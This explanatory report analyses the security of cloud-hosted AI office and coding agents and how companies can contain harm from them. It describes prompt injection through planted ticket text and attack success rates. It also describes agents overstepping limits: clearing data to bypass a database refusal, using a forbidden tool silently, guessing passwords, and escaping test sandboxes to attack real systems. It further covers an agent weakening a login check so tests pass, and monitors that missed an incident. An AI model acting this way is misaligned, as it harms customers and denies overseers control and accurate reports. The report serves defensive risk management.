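In the newer design, the harness and the code both run in a temporary sandbox in Anthropic's cloud. The sandbox can't reach the company's internal network, and the login tokens for connectors stay outside it. When a task needs a local file, the session reaches back to the laptop. If an employee on a train asks Cowork from a phone to summarise a salary spreadsheet on a computer at the office, this happens:

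1. The cloud session asks for the file through a connection that Anthropic operates.
2. The Claude desktop app on the office computer checks that the employee has connected the folder and that the employee's permissions allow the request.
3. The app sends the contents to the session, and Anthropic's servers process them.
4. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends, but saves the session and its files to the employee's Claude account.

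If the computer is asleep or the app is closed, the session can't get the spreadsheet.

The session can also use a browser on that computer, either one built into the desktop app or the employee's own Chrome. Websites then receive traffic from the employee's device, even when the employee gives instructions from a phone. If the device is on the company's private network, the browser may be able to open internal sites that the cloud sandbox can't reach. Anthropic warns that the company's list of allowed destinations doesn't apply to Claude in Chrome.

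Cowork's new design therefore separates the agent's code from the laptop better than its old one did. An attacker who broke out of the sandbox would reach Anthropic's machines, not the employee's. But the agent can still reach connected folders and signed-in websites, which matter more for office work than where a script runs. This access also makes a stolen Claude login more valuable, since a thief might be able to start a session from elsewhere and ask for files while the victim's app is online.

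Administrators can narrow this path by requiring an enrolled device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions, turning off both browsers, and blocking other local tools so that only the file tools for connected folders remain. They can also require a new approval for each sensitive action. On Enterprise plans, cloud sessions are off until an owner enables them. They are on by default on Team plans, so a small company on a Team plan may be sending local files to cloud sessions without having decided to.

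Moving sessions to the cloud also changes how the company can monitor them. For sessions on the laptop, Anthropic offers a beta feature that runs the company's endpoint security software inside the virtual machine. The feature doesn't cover cloud sessions, so the company has to rely on the records Anthropic provides. Those records are easier to manage in one respect, because laptop sessions store their history on each computer, where administrators can't delete it centrally.

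In late November 2026, Anthropic's guide for Team and Enterprise customers listed only two places to run a Cowork session, Anthropic's cloud and the user's computer, so company servers were not an option. A company might instead install the desktop app on a cloud desktop and run a "local" session there, but the app would have to start a virtual machine. A cloud desktop is usually a virtual machine itself and may not allow another inside it. If it doesn't, Cowork can still use files and the web but can't run code.

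The closest alternative is to build an office agent. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers build agents that stay in their AWS environment. WorkSpaces accepts agents that use MCP, so a company could in principle connect such an agent to a desktop that runs its old finance program. The company would then have to write and maintain the assistant that Cowork customers get ready-made, including the connections to mail and documents and the prompts for employee approval.

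## Agents that misuse access they were given

Moving an agent to a company server or a cloud desktop limits what it can reach, but not what it does with the access its job requires, such as the invoice agent's access to the finance program. This is the main gap in the security case for moving sessions.

Harm through legitimate access can start in three ways:

- *Injected instructions*: an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent acts on it.
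- *Mistakes*: the agent attempts the job the user asked for and gets it wrong.
- *Overreach*: the agent pursues the task past its intended limits, for example by working around a block.

### A badly merged customer database

Suppose a retailer's support manager asks an agent to merge the duplicate customer accounts described in a ticket. The session runs on a fresh virtual machine. Its credential lasts an hour and can change only the customer table, and the firewall allows connections only to the model, the ticket system and the database. The agent merges 1,200 pairs of accounts. In 300 of those pairs, the accounts belonged to different people, so 600 customers now share an account with a stranger and can see the stranger's address and orders.

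Neither the isolation nor the egress rules failed. No data went to an unapproved address, and the session was authorised to make the changes recorded in the database log. The same thing would have happened on the manager's laptop.

Any of the three causes could be behind it:

- An attacker added a comment to the ticket saying that accounts with the same surname and postcode are duplicates. One of the merged pairs joins the attacker's account to a neighbour's.
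- Nobody interfered, but the agent took a shared email address as proof that two accounts belonged to one person. Couples and small firms often share an address.
- The database refused to merge accounts with different birth dates. The agent cleared the birth dates and tried again, because the manager had asked for all the duplicates to be merged.

The company's controls kept the session from altering the payments table or sending the customer list to an outsider. But an investigator would need the transcript to find out why the merges went wrong, and the 600 customers would be equally exposed in each case.

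### Why models still follow planted text

The model receives the ticket's comments together with the manager's request. Developers train models to distrust instructions in files and web pages, but a model can't ignore them all. A programmer who types "set up the project as the README describes" wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. The model therefore has to judge which instructions the user would endorse. Attackers write theirs to look like legitimate ones, such as a rule for spotting duplicates, which the support manager would expect to find in that ticket.

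Agents that use a browser give an attacker more ways to do harm. Such an agent can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who gains influence over it can exploit all of these abilities, as Anthropic explains in an article on its defences. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but Opus 5 may have solved it for browser agents.

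### How often attacks succeed

The best public figures come from *system cards*, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

Other models did worse on the same benchmark. Attacks on Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against Luna, another version of GPT 5.6. An attacker with one try at Sol was more likely to succeed than one with 15 tries at Opus 5. For this risk, a company's choice of model may matter far more than its choice of machine.

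Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in three settings closer to real products. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning turned on:

| Setting | Extra safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
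| Operating a computer through its screen | Probes | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

*Probes* check the results of the agent's actions for planted instructions before the model acts on them. *Auto mode* adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

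The coding and screen tests favoured the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios and try each one 200 times. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so one who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

A newer model, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. But when tested as an agent without the usual product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This matters if someone with a stolen login gives the agent orders directly.

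A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th. A company that has tested its coding agent should still test its invoice agent separately.

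### Why a small rate matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Opus 5's single-attempt success rate of 0.2% gives an attacker whose planted text is read in 500 sessions a 63% chance (1 − 0.998^500) of succeeding in at least one. The hypothetical company's 200 developers run 600 sessions a day, so a line in a widely used package's documentation could reach 500 sessions in a day. At Sol's rate of 3.1%, the attacker would have about the same chance with 32 sessions.

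The formula works only if the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. In the coding test above, a success rate of 0.56% per attempt over 200 attempts should have produced at least one success in 67% of scenarios, or about 27 of the 40, but the actual number was 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time. With 100 tries, 63% of attackers succeeded, compared with the 99% the formula predicts.

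There were fewer successes than predicted because they were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weak. In the screen test, all the successful attacks on Opus 5, about 15 in 2,800, came from one of the 14 scenarios. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have faced a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, nearly 14 times the average, while a company whose work resembled the others would have seen no successful attacks. Sessions in a central fleet could easily share such a weakness because they run similar tasks from the same image.

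Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each one, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. A company can reduce *n* by noticing early attempts and blocking their source.

The perfect score in the browser test shows that successful attacks of the kind tested have become rare, but it doesn't rule them out. This is a big improvement on Opus 4.8's 81 vulnerable scenarios without safeguards. By the same formula, though, if 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time.

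### Mistakes and code that looks fine

Agents can make mistakes without being attacked, and better injection defences won't prevent those mistakes. In Anthropic's trials of Opus 5 before release, users complained that the model confidently made claims it couldn't support, sometimes based on data it had made up. A support manager might take such a claim as proof that an agent had checked every pair of accounts.

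Rates of destructive mistakes vary widely with the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% on one test and destructive behaviour in 18–25% of cases on another. The second test used prefilling, in which testers supply the beginning of the model's output. A company can't take either figure as the error rate for its own work.

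Companies rely heavily on employees to review each change a coding agent proposes. Suppose an agent fixes the failing tests in auth.ts by loosening the check on expired logins. The tests now all pass because none of them tries an expired login. The weakened check takes up two lines of a 400-line proposal. The reviewer, who has already read ten proposals that day, reads the description, sees that the tests pass, and approves it. The company's build system then releases the change, and a former employee's old login keeps working.

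The session needed only permission to propose a change to one repository, and the bad code went out through the company's own process for submitting code.

Functional tests, which check only whether code works, won't catch this kind of flaw. Endor Labs, a software security company, asked Claude Fable 5 to repair vulnerabilities in real programs without breaking them. The model's code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases and the security tests in 19.0%, so in at least 40.8% of cases the code worked but was insecure. Every task involved a security flaw, so the share of insecure code in everyday work could be much lower, and newer models may do better.

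The volume of agent work makes review harder. Suppose each of the 600 daily sessions produces a proposal, and 1% of the proposals contain a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 90% of the flawed proposals, three get through in a five-day week. If tired reviewers catch only 70%, nine get through. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how quickly missed flaws can increase when a company adds agents without adding reviewers.

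### Overreach in ordinary work

Agents also overstep when nobody has planted malicious content. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of early versions of Opus 5 and found the model trying to get around safety checks or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the replies it examined. In one case the model used a forbidden tool to open a website, after reasoning that the rule couldn't really apply, and didn't tell the user. In another it guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service.

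That rate is very low, but a single session can contain many replies. At 600 sessions a day with 50 replies each, 0.01% would be three cases a day. Technical limits can stop some of them. One early version of the model tried to search the web from a sandbox that didn't allow it, but failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness it was trying to exploit.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, evaded limits in its own web tool and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

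An agent needs little access to cause trouble. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it might have information about the case and leaving the name and contact fields blank. Anyone with a web browser can submit a tip, so the model did not have to steal a password or break out of a sandbox. A firewall that allowed the police website would have let the tip through.

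### When the operator's own environment fails

Companies that host their own sessions also depend on configuring their networks correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

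In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran the session from various points with clearer evidence, but the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 made an error more relevant to an ordinary company network. It recognised that its target was a real business, but assumed the business was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's. An agent on a company host might similarly assume that it is allowed to use an internal database because someone forgot to close it off. Narrow network rules therefore help to prevent overreach as well as theft.

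Anthropic took months to find all the incidents. It missed one from January 2026 in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It identified that incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Few companies could search on that scale. A simpler safeguard is to have a program in every session image regularly try to reach an address that should be blocked, and to send an alert if it succeeds.

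The September account partly supports the case for isolation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, covers a test in which the connection was open on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, so a plausible author's name doesn't show that a proposed change is safe.

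According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's models had also broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

These tests are poor evidence of how often an office or coding agent will attack anyone. The models had been told to carry out cyberattacks, and the testers had removed the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally include. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It has also become less common. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled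 tests.

Test rates can also overstate or understate how often agents misbehave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse. A company would learn more by reviewing its own agents' records than from any published percentage.

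### Permissions, approval and undo

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance with America's National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the AI company TinyFish. It also strongly recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

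The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems where several agents work together, each with its own permissions. The guidance applies just as well to the retailer's single agent, but the retailer still has to turn it into specific rules.

Narrower permissions are the natural first step. The retailer could let the session merge accounts but not edit birth dates, which would have stopped the overreach. It could also cap each session at 50 merges, which would limit the harm from any cause but split a legitimate job of 900 merges into 18 sessions. Permissions that allow good merges also allow bad ones, so they reduce the damage without preventing it.

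The company can also use separate sessions to read untrusted material and to take consequential actions. One session reads the ticket, without permission to change anything, and produces a list of account numbers in a fixed format. A second session, which can merge accounts, receives only those numbers and a matching rule written by the company. A planted sentence can't get into a list that accepts only numbers. If the first session passed on a written summary instead, the summary could include the attacker's instruction.

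An attacker could still influence which account numbers go on the list, so something has to check that the names and birth dates match. An ordinary program can do this and carry out the merges without using a model that the attacker could mislead. The separation works less well for tasks such as debugging, where the agent has to read an error message, change the code and read the next message.

Human approval is most useful for steps that nobody can reverse, such as making a payment, sending a message to an outsider (like the false police tip) or permanently deleting records. If the company requires approval for everything else too, people will stop reading the requests, as they do with prompts on laptops.

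The approval request also has to show the effect of the action, such as "1,200 pairs to merge, 300 with different birth dates." The mismatched dates give a manager a reason to stop, whereas a manager who sees only a database command will probably approve it. The company's own software should calculate these numbers, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may describe it wrongly.

A company can make many actions reversible if it prepares for them. The retailer could keep the original accounts for 30 days with a record of each merge. An engineer could then undo the 300 bad merges and leave the other 900 alone. Restoring last night's backup would be much worse, because it would also undo the good merges and lose the day's orders. The agent must not have permission to delete the originals or the backups. Reversible changes protect the accuracy of data better than its secrecy, because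 a customer who has seen a stranger's address may still know it after the merge is undone.

Reviewing a sample of the output works well against widespread mistakes. If a quarter of the merges are wrong, a person who checks 20 at random has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one. But if an attacker has arranged a single bad merge among 1,200, the same check has a 1.7% chance of finding it. The company should also search for suspicious cases, such as merges involving a recently created account.

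For code, the company can require security tests and a second reviewer for changes to logins, payments and permissions. It can also limit the size of each proposed change. The two weakened lines in auth.ts would have been easier to notice in a 20-line change than in a 400-line one.

Another model can help review an agent's actions, but it can also be misled. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the September incidents, those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers in auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A company that uses a model to review code could withhold the agent's explanation so that the model judges only the code change.

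### Treating agents as insiders

Security teams already have methods for managing people with legitimate access who might make a mistake, overstep their authority or be tricked. They give employees only the rights their jobs require, split sensitive tasks between two people, record what happens and cancel access quickly when something goes wrong. Treating an agent as an insider means applying the same methods to it. The joint government guidance similarly recommends fitting agents into an organisation's existing approach to security and risk.

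Comparing an agent to a new employee is useful because it assumes that the agent already has access. The comparison leads a team to ask who approves the agent's payments, a question it might miss if it thought of the agent as software and asked only whether an outsider could break into it.

Some of these controls are easier to apply to agents than to employees. A company can give an agent new rights for each task and withdraw them an hour later. It can record everything the agent does without the discomfort this could cause an employee, although the records may still contain employees' words. It can also rerun a situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 transcript, to find out what affected the agent's decision.

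Other controls depend on things that only people have. Employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and most hesitate before doing something that looks wrong. A company can't rely on either with an agent. Investigators looking for a dishonest employee also consider debts, grudges and unusual working hours, but these don't help explain why an agent merged the wrong accounts.

Agents can also fail together, which employees seldom do. A fraudster who deceives one clerk still has to deceive the next, who may be more suspicious or ask a colleague. If a planted sentence works on one agent session, it may work on hundreds that use the same model and read the same page. For the same reason, having a second agent approve a payment adds little protection if both run on the same model.

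An employee's long clean record is some evidence of how that person will behave next year, but an agent's record may not carry over when the company changes the agent's model, which can happen several times a year. Even models from the same developer can differ sharply. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Before giving a new model the old one's permissions, the company should repeat its tests on the tasks the agent will do.
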